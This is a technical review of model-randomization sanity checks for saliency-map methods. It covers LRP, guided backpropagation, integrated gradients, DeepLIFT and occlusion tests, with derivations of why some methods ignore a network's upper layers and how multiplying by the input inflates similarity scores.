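Sixt and colleagues tested whether other modified backpropagation methods also fail. They applied cascading randomization to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and compared the maps by SSIM. Randomizing the last layer inverted some maps. To avoid counting this as a change, they compared each original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM.

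For some methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the cascade had reached the convolutional layers, while the maps from the other methods changed. DeepLIFT, which sends back differences from a reference input, was the only modified backpropagation method whose maps changed.

| Method | How it changes the backward pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, LRP-α1β0 | Passes on positive contributions only, in shares | Fails |
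| LRP-α2β1 | Gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones | Fails |
| PatternAttribution | Multiplies the weights by an estimate of the signal in the data | Fails |
| Deconvolution | Drops negative signals, ignores which ReLUs were active | Fails |
| RectGrad | Keeps only the largest signals, here the top 2 per cent | Fails |
| Guided backpropagation | Drops negative signals and signals at inactive ReLUs | Fails |
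| DeepLIFT | Tracks positive and negative differences and lets them mix | Passes |

LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, and the numbers after α and β are the weights for positive and negative contributions. The table omits the form of LRP that reduces to gradient × input, which Sixt and colleagues count as a gradient method.

They explain most of the failures with linear algebra. At each layer, LRP-α1β0 multiplies the score vector by a matrix with no negative entries. As more of these matrices are multiplied together, their product converges to a rank-1 matrix $C = a\,b^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. For any vector $v$ passed down from the upper layers, the result is $Cv = (b \cdot v)\,a$, a multiple of $a$. The upper layers therefore affect only the factor $b \cdot v$, which is removed when the map is normalized. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone.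 Each further multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of the old ones, so the cone narrows toward a single direction. The convergence theorem excludes a few cases, such as matrices whose limit has two columns at right angles.

Two units per layer are enough to watch this happen. Let every layer hand down the scores with the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.567 \\ 0.425 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}$$

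If the whole score starts at the first unit, the two units four layers down receive 0.575 and 0.425. If it starts at the second unit, they receive 0.567 and 0.433. After eight layers the two results agree to about four decimal places, so two classes that begin with opposite evidence end with almost the same map.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by propagating two random score vectors down from an upper layer and computing the cosine between them at each layer. Nearly every method in the failing group reached a cosine of at least 0.99. For LRP-α1β0, the median cosine was within a millionth of 1 even in a small six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Giving more weight to negative contributions, as LRP-α5β4 does, slowed the convergence on VGG-16, but the maps were also noisier.

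The best evidence for the explanation is an experiment on DeepLIFT, which lets negative scores contribute to positive ones, and the reverse, at each layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. The evidence for PatternAttribution is weaker, because they could not prove convergence and relied on one set of estimated patterns. The theorem also does not cover guided backpropagation, deconvolution or RectGrad. These methods apply an additional ReLU or threshold during the backward pass, so it is no longer a product of fixed matrices. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

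Given Binder and colleagues' objection to the top-down cascade, a fairly high SSIM doesn't prove a defect here. But Sixt and colleagues also ran a test in which they left all the weights trained and changed only the class to be explained. The failing methods still had an SSIM close to 1 between the maps for the correct class and a random one, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP-α1β0 gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". An intact lower network can explain why the two maps have something in common, but not why they are nearly identical.

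Researchers have tried to fix LRP by using a different rule in the layers near the output. One combination applies gradient × input in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps change under cascading randomization, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly whole regions become lighter or darker, much as one would expect from guided Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination did not prevent the convergence.

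The theorem also helps judge newer methods before anyone runs the test on them. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) split a trained ReLU network into two networks with only non-negative weights, whose outputs differ by exactly the original score. They use the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$ to carry the two parts through each layer separately. One of their saliency methods, SplitLRP, applies LRP to the pair. They consider the lack of negative weights an advantage for explanation because nothing in such a network cancels.

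Sixt and colleagues' argument implies that the same property should be a weakness. If the activations are also non-negative, SplitLRP propagates its scores through non-negative matrices whose shares add up to 1, as LRP-α1β0 does, so its maps should become insensitive to the upper layers. How insensitive they become depends on the layer at which the user reads the map. For VGG-16, Zimmermann and Loho chose a layer in the last convolutional block. This leaves only a few matrix multiplications, but three of them are in fully connected layers, where convergence is fastest. For ResNet-18, they chose the first convolution, which comes after almost the whole chain of multiplications. In a variant of the method, they also subtract one network's map from the other's, which reintroduces negative values but cannot restore differences that both maps have already lost.

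### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld extend their objection about MNIST to the 2018 results on ImageNet. Most ImageNet photographs also contain one centred object that determines the label, so the guided backpropagation maps of a trained and a random network could be similar even if the method is not at fault.

They put this in causal terms. The task influences which weights the network learns, and it also influences which images the tester feeds in. Comparing a trained with a random network on a single task therefore mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the images. Their remedy is to compare the networks for every task $t$ to which the image $x$ could belong and to average the differences:

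$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big) \cdot \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $E$ is the saliency map. With only one task, this is the 2018 comparison with complete randomization.

In their simplest experiment, they deleted the bottom half of every MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. If this task and ordinary MNIST are equally common, a whole digit comes from the new task with probability ⅓ and from ordinary MNIST with probability ⅔, because only half of the new task's images are whole. They accept that on ordinary MNIST the trained and random networks give about the same guided backpropagation maps. On the new task the two maps clearly differed, so the difference averaged over both tasks is not zero.

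Their other experiments put several objects into one image. In one experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added, each to 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and neither map looked like a random network's.

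For natural images, Yona and Greenfeld used pairs of small photographs. One photograph in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other came from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was the class of the photograph from the first group, and that photograph's position in the pair varied at random. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 until it reached about 77 per cent test accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when applied to a random ResNet-18 or to the pretrained network before fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned network, it highlighted the espresso but not the other photograph. The plain gradient did the same in all these experiments, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the test to prefer one method over the other.

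These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, which Adebayo and colleagues have themselves withdrawn. They don't refute the claim that it is insensitive to the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared a few example maps by eye, without similarity scores or cascading randomization. In each of their tasks, the convolutional layers can learn to suppress whatever is irrelevant, and guided backpropagation is sensitive to those layers. If it ignores the upper layers, as the evidence from VGG-16 indicates, the espresso stands out because the lower layers have learned to suppress the baboon.

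Their design also doesn't require the network to preserve both objects. The digit network can do its task without the rectangle, as can the pair network without the baboon. An ordinary ImageNet classifier, by contrast, has separate scores for cats and dogs, so its convolutional layers have to preserve information about both animals, and its upper layers select between them. In this kind of classifier, the maps for different classes are nearly the same.

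Two further experiments would distinguish between these interpretations. One could reset only the output layer of the digit network and check whether guided backpropagation still highlights the digit. One could also train a single network with shared convolutional layers and two outputs, one for the digit and one for the added shape, and compare the maps for the two outputs. The theory of Nie and colleagues implies that the digit would stay highlighted in the first experiment and that the two maps would be nearly identical in the second. If those maps clearly differed, the case against guided backpropagation would be much weaker.

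Until someone runs those experiments, Yona and Greenfeld's results probably limit the scope of the failure without overturning it. Guided backpropagation can show which parts of an image the convolutional layers respond to, and on some tasks that is enough to reveal that a network is responding to the wrong object. But when a network has to recognise two classes, the method is a poor guide to why the network assigned an image to one class over the other.

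## Results for integrated gradients and gradient × input

Integrated gradients and gradient × input pass the test only when the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. In the 2018 experiments, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity stayed high, and the object remained visible in the maps. The maps depend on the learned weights, but a viewer can hardly see this because both methods multiply by the input, which copies the image into the map whatever the weights are.

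### The split verdict

Adebayo and colleagues call this result a dichotomy between visual perception and numerical ranking, and they don't say whether either method passes or fails. They found the same when they reset single layers, with the structure of the input still visible in both methods' maps. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, confirmed this for gradient × input on VGG-19. A bird stayed recognisable whichever layer they reset, whether the maps showed absolute scores or showed positive scores in red and negative scores in blue.

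Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, doesn't remove the outline either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the averaged maps from 2018 as very similar to the plain ones and perhaps slightly worse. This is expected because every noisy copy contains the same image.

The 2018 curves have no printed values, but Zimmermann and Loho give numbers for a similar experiment. They reset the three fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16 and averaged the similarities over a set of ImageNet photographs:

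| Method | Spearman, signed | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.365 | 0.716 |

Integrated gradients and gradient × input show considerable similarity when measured by SSIM but almost none when measured by signed rank correlation. The same experiment supports the expectation that SplitLRP ignores the upper layers, since its rank correlation stayed at 0.999 or higher.

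The low signed correlations are weaker evidence of sensitivity than they seem because, as with the plain gradient, random output weights make the signed correlation average zero over draws even if the map keeps its whole pattern. In a single draw, the correlation can also be far from zero for all images at once, which may explain the 0.274 for DeepLIFT. To tell whether the pattern has changed, a tester has to compare maps of absolute values and work out how much similarity the image alone would produce.

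### How the image gets into the map

The linear model $S(x) = w \cdot x$ is the simplest example of this effect. Its gradient map is $w$, and its integrated-gradients map is $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. If the weights are random, the first map is white noise, but the second is a noisy version of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues give the result as $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$. The extra factor of ½ appears because they differentiate $S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))$ with respect to $x$, which produces a factor of $\alpha$ that integrates to ½ from 0 to 1. The standard definition instead takes the gradient of $S$ at each point of the line, which is $w$, but it leads to the same conclusion.

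To test whether the effect carries over to photographs, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers for ImageNet images. For each image $x$, they drew two random vectors $u$ and $v$ from a truncated normal or uniform distribution, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v as they increased the noise. The image dominated both products, even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this kind "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look noisy.

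The size of the effect depends on the contrast of the image. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log |x_i u_i| = \log |x_i| + \log |u_i|$$

The term $\log |x_i|$ is the same in both products, and $\log |u_i|$ is independent noise. The rank correlation of the absolute products is therefore high if $\log |x_i|$ varies much more between pixels than $\log |u_i|$, whose standard deviation is 1.11 for normally distributed $u_i$. If the pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of $\log |x_i|$ is 1, and the expected rank correlation is about 0.4. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the standard deviation is only 0.2, and the correlation is about 0.05. The input therefore affects the ranking much less for a washed-out photograph than for one with deep shadows.

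A reviewer of the 2018 submission by Adebayo and colleagues doubted that the effect, shown mainly on MNIST's mostly black images, would hold for photographs. The reviewer expected strong enough noise to change the rank correlation on ImageNet, and the authors added ImageNet results in response. However, for random vectors centred on zero, stronger noise could not have changed the rank correlation, because doubling $u$ doubles every entry of $x \odot u$ and leaves the order of the pixels unchanged.

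The reviewer mainly objected to the special role of zero. In MNIST, zero stands for the absence of a stroke, but in a photograph there is no reason to treat black differently from grey or white. The colour that counts as zero can also depend on the software: if it rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, as is common for Inception networks, gradient × input suppresses mid-grey pixels instead of black ones. The reviewer saw the role of zero as the main reason to avoid such methods, and their behaviour under randomization as a side effect of it.

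The multiplication can also be defended. Integrated gradients is meant to divide the difference in score between the image and the baseline among the pixels, and a pixel that equals its baseline value cannot account for any of it. In the linear model, pixel $i$ contributes exactly $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, whether $w_i$ is learned or random. Maps from a trained and a random network can therefore both show the shape of the image and both be correct.

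### The reply by Sundararajan and Taly

The workshop paper had reported rank correlations of nearly 1 for integrated gradients on MNIST. In reply, Sundararajan and Taly attributed these values to its comparison of absolute scores and its inclusion of pixels that score zero by construction. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero for every black pixel, whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so the maps from the trained and randomized networks agree on most pixels.

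For large maps, we can calculate exactly how much this raises the correlation. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute scores are independent. Let the ranks run from 0 to 1. Absolute scores can't be negative, so the zeros occupy the lowest ranks, and each receives the average of those ranks, $p/2$. The other pixels have ranks between $p$ and 1, with an average of $(1 + p)/2$.

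The averages of the two groups differ by ½, which adds $p(1-p)/4$ to the variance of each map's ranks and the same amount to their covariance. The non-zero pixels also differ among themselves. Their ranks are spread evenly over an interval of length $1 - p$, which adds $(1-p)^3/12$ to the variance. It adds nothing to the covariance, because the scores are independent. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

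$$\rho = \frac{p(1-p)/4}{p(1-p)/4 + (1-p)^3/12} = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were zero.

If the non-zero scores have a rank correlation of $r$ among themselves, the numerator becomes $3p + r(1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.8$, the overall correlation is 1 if the non-zero pixels keep their order and 0.97 even if their order reverses completely. An absolute rank correlation over a whole MNIST image is therefore almost useless for this test. SSIM has a similar problem, because any patch that is zero in both maps has an SSIM of 1.

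Sundararajan and Taly ran the cascade again on a convolutional network with three hidden layers and compared the maps for 50 random MNIST images in three ways:

| Comparison | Result of the cascade |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Stays high |
| Absolute scores, non-zero pixels only | Drops at the output layer, then levels off near 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | Drops to 0 |

The plateau in the second row matches the rank correlation they found between products of an image and random vectors, which averaged 0.424 (99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). After randomization, the maps from the trained and random networks are therefore about as similar as two products of the image with unrelated noise. This is better evidence of sensitivity than the drop to zero in the third row, which the random signs of the output weights would produce anyway.

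Keeping the signs also removes the artefact caused by the shared zeros, which then rank between the negative and positive scores. If negative and positive scores are about equally common, the zeros have the same average rank as the other pixels and no longer raise the correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly made a similar argument about how the maps are displayed. Absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so they showed positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. With this display, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as more layers were randomized. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. They studied only integrated gradients on MNIST, but thought the same issues would probably affect other methods and tasks.

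### What the conference paper changed

Adebayo and colleagues say that their conference paper addresses these concerns. It gives signed and absolute correlations separately and shows maps both in two colours and in absolute values. Binder and colleagues later wrote that the original tests used unsigned scores and that integrated gradients "suddenly passes" once the signs are kept. That describes the workshop paper, but the conference paper already includes the drop in the signed correlation.

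However, it does not mention leaving out the shared zeros, so its absolute correlations for MNIST and Fashion MNIST still contain the artefact and are weak evidence. The results on Inception v3 are more informative because few pixels in a photograph are exactly black, but differences in brightness account for part of the similarity there too.

The warning about visual inspection still holds after this exchange. In the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for networks trained on shuffled labels. The signs of the scores changed, but the digit was still clearly visible, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for legitimate explanations. Colour does not reliably solve the problem. To spot the change in Gupta and Arora's red and blue birds, a viewer would have to notice which parts are red and which are blue, and know what the trained network's map looked like.

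Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that careless visualizations can lose information. They call for further work on how viewers interpret the difference between the maps. Adebayo and colleagues concede that their normalization hides completeness, but argue that this does not affect how people perceive the maps.

### DeepLIFT and ε-LRP

DeepLIFT and ε-LRP should behave much like gradient × input, because they reduce to it in ReLU networks with a zero baseline and no biases. The step for ε-LRP is short. Let $a_i$ be the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $z_j$ the weighted sum at $j$. ε-LRP passes the share $a_i w_{ij} / z_j$ of unit $j$'s relevance down to unit $i$, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If unit $j$ is active and its relevance is $z_j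 g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the class score at $j$, the share is

$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot z_j g_j = a_i w_{ij} g_j$$

when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Adding up the shares from all units $j$ gives $a_i$ times the gradient at $i$. At the bottom layer, $a_i$ is the pixel value, so the result is gradient × input.

Adebayo and colleagues tested both methods only on MNIST. In the appendix, they plot the signed and absolute rank correlations under cascading randomization, but they don't give the numerical values or say whether either method passes the test. The shared black pixels affect the absolute rank correlations here too.

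*Playing the Network Backward* provides figures for larger networks. The study reset all convolutional and linear layers but kept the trained normalization layers, and in the vision transformer also some attention weights and the embeddings. It then compared absolute maps for 565 ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives the rank correlation followed by the HOG correlation:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
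|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 / 0.340 | 0.224 / 0.351 | not tested |
| ε-LRP | 0.341 / 0.457 | 0.250 / 0.393 | 0.165 / 0.300 |

After randomization, the maps from the three methods that multiply by the input stay more similar to the originals than the gradient's maps do, on every network and under both measures. Their rank correlations lie between 0.17 and 0.34, below the 0.4 that an image with an even spread of brightness would produce by itself. The image could therefore account for all of the remaining similarity. Confirming this would require comparing the maps of two independently randomized networks. The study made such a comparison for its measure of paths through the network but did not report one for the maps.

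These values also limit what we can conclude from DeepLIFT's earlier pass. Sixt and colleagues counted it as passing because its SSIM fell while that of the modified backpropagation methods stayed close to 1. The drop shows that DeepLIFT's maps depend on the upper layers, but not that a viewer could tell a trained network's map from a random network's.

### Leaving out the input multiplier

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication by comparing ordinary integrated gradients with a "local" version that averages the gradients along the line but doesn't multiply by $x - \bar{x}$. They ran the cascade on an Inception network, with ten random draws for each step. From the third step on, the local maps looked random, while the ordinary maps still showed the image. The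 SSIM of the local version was about half that of the ordinary version.

The two versions were indistinguishable under Spearman correlation, which dropped to about zero for both when the researchers reset the output layer and stayed there. The multiplier thus affects how the maps look and their SSIM scores, but it has no visible effect on the signed ranking. DeepLIFT was also clearly sensitive to the weights once the researchers removed its multiplier.

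Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users look at their maps with and without the multiplier. The version without it, called the local version, shows the score's average sensitivity to each pixel along the line from the baseline to the input. Its values don't add up to the change in score, so users who need each pixel's contribution can't switch to it, but they can use it to check how much of the visible structure comes from the image.

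They also point out that randomization can make the network's function less smooth, which makes the sum that approximates the integral less accurate. They suggest using more steps. A tester can check the sum's accuracy, for both the trained and the randomized network, by comparing the total of the scores with the change in the network's output between the baseline and the input.

The same study applied the test to BERT, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients scores every number in the list, and the researchers summed these scores for each token. After randomization, the median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. The researchers attribute this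 to the summation, in which positive and negative scores cancel, and to the lack of visible structure in embeddings.

They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. The evidence for this is weak, because they mainly used SSIM for images and signed cosine similarity for text. Signed measures tend towards zero after the output layer is randomized, and the signed rank correlation for images was also close to zero. Absolute token scores would have made the comparison fairer. Single sentences are also too short for precise comparisons. The rank correlation of two unrelated lists of seven scores has a standard deviation of 0.41, and the text correlations did vary more than those for images.

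Gupta and Arora still multiply the gradient by the input, but they filter the map afterwards. Their method, competitive gradient × input, computes a map for every class. A pixel with a positive score for the chosen class stays in the map only if no other class gives it a higher score, and a pixel with a negative score stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels are set to zero. For example, a pixel that scores 0.5 for "junco" and 0.7 for "robin" is set to zero in the junco map because its robin score is higher.

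On VGG-19, the filtered maps went almost blank as soon as any layer was reset, which follows from the filter's design. With random output weights, each of the $k$ classes is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or lowest score, so a pixel survives with a probability of about $2/k$, or 0.2 per cent for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. (Gupta and Arora's rough estimate is $1/k$.) The filter would blank out a random network's map however well it worked on a trained one, so passing the test is little evidence that it keeps the right pixels in a trained network.

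### A weather model with control comparisons

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, used comparisons that separate the effect of the input from that of the weights. GNN-VIEW is a visual tool for developers of weather and ocean models based on graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points on the globe. It explains a forecast for one place and variable with integrated gradients or gradient × input. Lucatelli and colleagues tested both methods on a weather model by resetting all its weights at once, with five different seeds, and computing four kinds of correlation:

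| Comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Trained map and random map | The randomization test itself |
| Two random maps from different seeds | Similarity that arises without any learning |
| Trained map and input | How far the map repeats the input |
| Random map and input | The same for an untrained network |

They chose Pearson correlation because a forecast depends mostly on nearby points, which leaves nearly all of the map close to zero. Those near-zero values alone would have made Spearman correlation high, much as the black pixels do in MNIST. They also summed the absolute scores for each input variable and compared the resulting rankings.

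For a forecast during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained model's integrated-gradients maps resembled the random models' maps less than the random models' maps resembled each other, and the same was true of the rankings. The pattern held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient × input gave similar results. Lucatelli and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients does fairly well on this test, in contrast to its reputation from 2018. The comparison between random models makes this convincing, because if the maps reflected only the input and the architecture, a trained model's map would resemble a random one as much as two random ones resemble each other.

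The comparison with the input is less conclusive. The maps had almost no correlation with the input, but the same would be true if they were the input multiplied by noise. If the values of the input $x$ and of a random vector $u$ both follow a standard normal distribution, the product $x \odot u$ has zero expected correlation with $x$, because the random signs cancel out. The absolute values $|x \odot u|$ and $|x|$, however, have a correlation of 0.62. The rankings of variables, which use absolute scores, were related to the size of the inputs. Also correlating the absolute maps with the absolute input would show whether the input's structure is present within each variable too.

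## What a score does and does not support

Testers can use a randomization score to check whether a method's maps depend on the learned weights, or to rank methods on the assumption that a larger change after randomization means a better method. Suppose two methods have SSIMs of 0.2 and 0.4 after complete randomization. Both pass the check, because their maps depend on the weights. Ranking the first method higher needs a further argument, because the test does not show that a good map has to change as much as possible.

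Hedström and colleagues describe the original test as ranking methods by how fast the similarity falls. In their description, a faster fall indicates a more faithful method, one whose maps better reflect what the model's output depends on. Binder and colleagues reject this use. In their 2022 preprint, they argued that the score cannot separate two methods that both pass. In the version published at the CVPR conference in 2023, they advised against using the score to distinguish between methods at all. They still accept the test's premise that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations.

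### The gap with occlusion tests

An occlusion test gradually alters the image and leaves the network unchanged. If a map is faithful, hiding the patches with the highest scores should quickly lower the network's confidence in the class. Binder and colleagues see this test as the counterpart of the randomization test, which gradually scrambles the model, so they expected the two to agree on which methods are good.

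They compared the tests on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the randomization test, they ran the cascade and measured SSIM. For the occlusion test, they made a blurred copy of each image, picked the 30 patches with the highest average scores, and replaced them one at a time with the matching patches from the blurred copy. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide, and 30 of the larger ones cover at most about 13 per cent of a 224 × 224 image.

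Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the randomization test, but substantially better than all three in the occlusion test. Ranking these methods by randomization score would therefore have favored the three that were worse at finding influential patches.

*Playing the Network Backward* provides figures for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 565 ImageNet photographs. The first column gives the absolute rank correlation after randomization. The other two are occlusion-type measures, for which lower values are better:

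| Method | Rank correlation | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.003 | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 7.02 | 5.03 |
| LRP-γ | 0.027 | 6.64 | 4.45 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 6.43 | 4.58 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0.454 | 6.97 | 4.85 |

The randomization score doesn't predict the occlusion results here. The gradient's maps changed almost completely when the model's parameters were randomized, yet the gradient is the worst of these methods on both occlusion measures. LRP-α2β1 kept by far the most similarity and still did better than the gradient on both. The two rankings aren't simply opposites, though, because LRP-γ does well in all three columns.

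Occlusion tests are also imperfect. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a partly occluded image is somewhat implausible, and that different ways of hiding a patch give different measurements. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) gives an example from aerial photography in which blacking out part of a field raised a network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. The rest of the image still showed farmland, and the training images probably contained no black rectangles.

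The blurring could also favour some methods. Blurring removes a lot of detail from a patch full of edges but barely changes a uniform one. A method that traces edges would therefore select the patches that blurring changes most, even if it ignored the network. An edge detector would be a good control for this, but the comparison did not include one.

The randomization and occlusion tests also measure different things. In a photograph with one main object, hiding the object lowers the score of the correct class, so a map that highlights the object does well in the occlusion test even if it would look the same for every other class. Guided backpropagation can therefore be good at finding influential patches while barely depending on the upper layers, which separate the classes. The disagreement between the tests is strong evidence against ranking methods by randomization scores, but it does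 not overturn the finding about the upper layers.

Binder and colleagues defend occlusion by arguing that it examines the trained model people actually use. Nobody would deploy a partly randomized network, and they don't think ranking saliency methods by the cascade answers any practical question about a trained model. This objection is weaker against the binary check, which uses the random network only as a control.

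### Why a faithful map should change only partly

Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, noise lowers the similarity between maps, as their theorem on SSIM shows. Second, resetting the top layers only partly changes the network's behaviour, so a faithful map should also change only partly.

When the test randomizes a network's upper layers $g$ and leaves its lower layers $\phi$ intact, the output is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful method should therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

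Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for photographs labelled "tench" (a fish), "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, the fingers holding it, the ball and the flagstick stood out before and after randomization, while the lake, the grass and the skin stayed low in relevance. They also explained the summed activations of layer 12 without the upper layers, and uniform areas such as the lake were already less relevant.

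The formula for shared zeros in the previous section shows how much similarity this can produce. If the lower layers ignore 30 per cent of the pixels and the scores of the rest become unrelated, the absolute rank correlation is still 0.65. The signed correlation is about zero if positive and negative scores are equally common. Real networks rarely ignore a pixel completely, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they support the warning by Binder and colleagues that absolute scores make the problem worse.

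Skip connections preserve more than irrelevance, because they carry the signal around a reset layer. Binder and colleagues approximate the layers above as linear and write the output as

$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

where $\theta_R$ are the randomized weights and $B$ does not depend on them. For a method that explains a sum by adding up the explanations of its parts, the map is also a sum of a part that changes and a part that stays the same. If the constant part accounts for 80 per cent of the map's variance and the changing parts are unrelated, the maps have a correlation of 0.8 even though the method is faithful.

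In the ResNet-34 example, the class scores stayed clearly correlated after the reset. LRP separated the part of the map that came through the skip connection from the part that came through the random weights. The skip-connection part hardly changed, while the other part changed a great deal but was too weak to affect the total much. This argument applies to independent randomization. A cascade resets the output layer first, so the class scores change from the start, although the skip connections below still pass on the trained features.

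The last part of the argument covers all ReLU networks. Suppose a unit with random weights receives a set of strong activations $X_L$ and a set of weak ones $X_S$, none of them negative. Every strong activation is at least $K$ times as large as every weak one. Let $C_L$ and $C_S$ be the sums that the two sets contribute to the unit, each activation multiplied by its weight. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, $C_L$ and $C_S$ are also normal with mean zero, and their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues uses this to bound the probability that the weak set contributes at least as much as the strong set, given that the strong set contributes positively:

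$$P(C_S \ge C_L \mid C_L > 0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

where $|X_L|$ and $|X_S|$ are the numbers of activations in the sets. If the sets are equally large and $K = 5$, the probability is at most 0.06. So the regions of the image that activate the last intact layer most strongly will probably dominate the next layer too, even though its weights are random.

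The bound rises to 0.17 if there are nine weak activations for every strong one, as with a small object on a large background. Binder and colleagues also give a bound for average contributions, which correspond more closely to how bright two regions look in a map. The same nine-to-one ratio lowers that bound to 0.02. Ignoring signs doubles the probabilities, because a large negative contribution then counts as much as a positive one. For sets of equal size and $K = 5$, the weak set has the larger absolute contribution up to 13 per cent of the time.

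To check that trained networks have such uneven activations, Binder and colleagues measured them in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 over 1,000 images. In each layer, they compared the strongest 5 to 15 per cent of activations with the weakest 10 to 50 per cent. The resulting probabilities were low. In some layers of ResNet-50, the probabilities were practically zero because most of the weak activations were zero.

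The theorem is about activations, so applying it to saliency maps requires another step. Binder and colleagues prove that, for inputs to a single unit, gradient × input, Shapley values and one form of LRP give higher scores to inputs with larger positive contributions. Neither the plain gradient nor guided backpropagation has this property. If one input has the value 10 and the weight 0.1, and another has the value 1 and the weight 0.5, their contributions are 1 and 0.5. But both methods pass back only the weights, so they rank the second input higher. The theorem therefore explains LRP better than it explains guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues' analysis of how guided backpropagation rebuilds the image is a more direct explanation for that method.

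For whole networks, Binder and colleagues rely on example maps and do not calculate how similar a faithful method's maps should be at each step of a cascade. Their argument shows that some similarity is legitimate, but not that every degree of similarity is.

They suggest two ways to allow for the expected similarity. A tester could compare only the pixels that matter to the intact layers, or remove whatever passes through the skip connections before comparing the maps. Both would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would lose its main advantage, which is that it works the same way for every network. Randomizing from the bottom up may also help, since it destroys the strong activations at the start.

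Anyone who tunes a saliency method to get the lowest similarity after randomization may therefore be choosing the settings that produce the noisiest maps. For SmoothGrad, that could mean averaging over as few copies of the input as possible, even though the purpose of averaging is to reduce noise.

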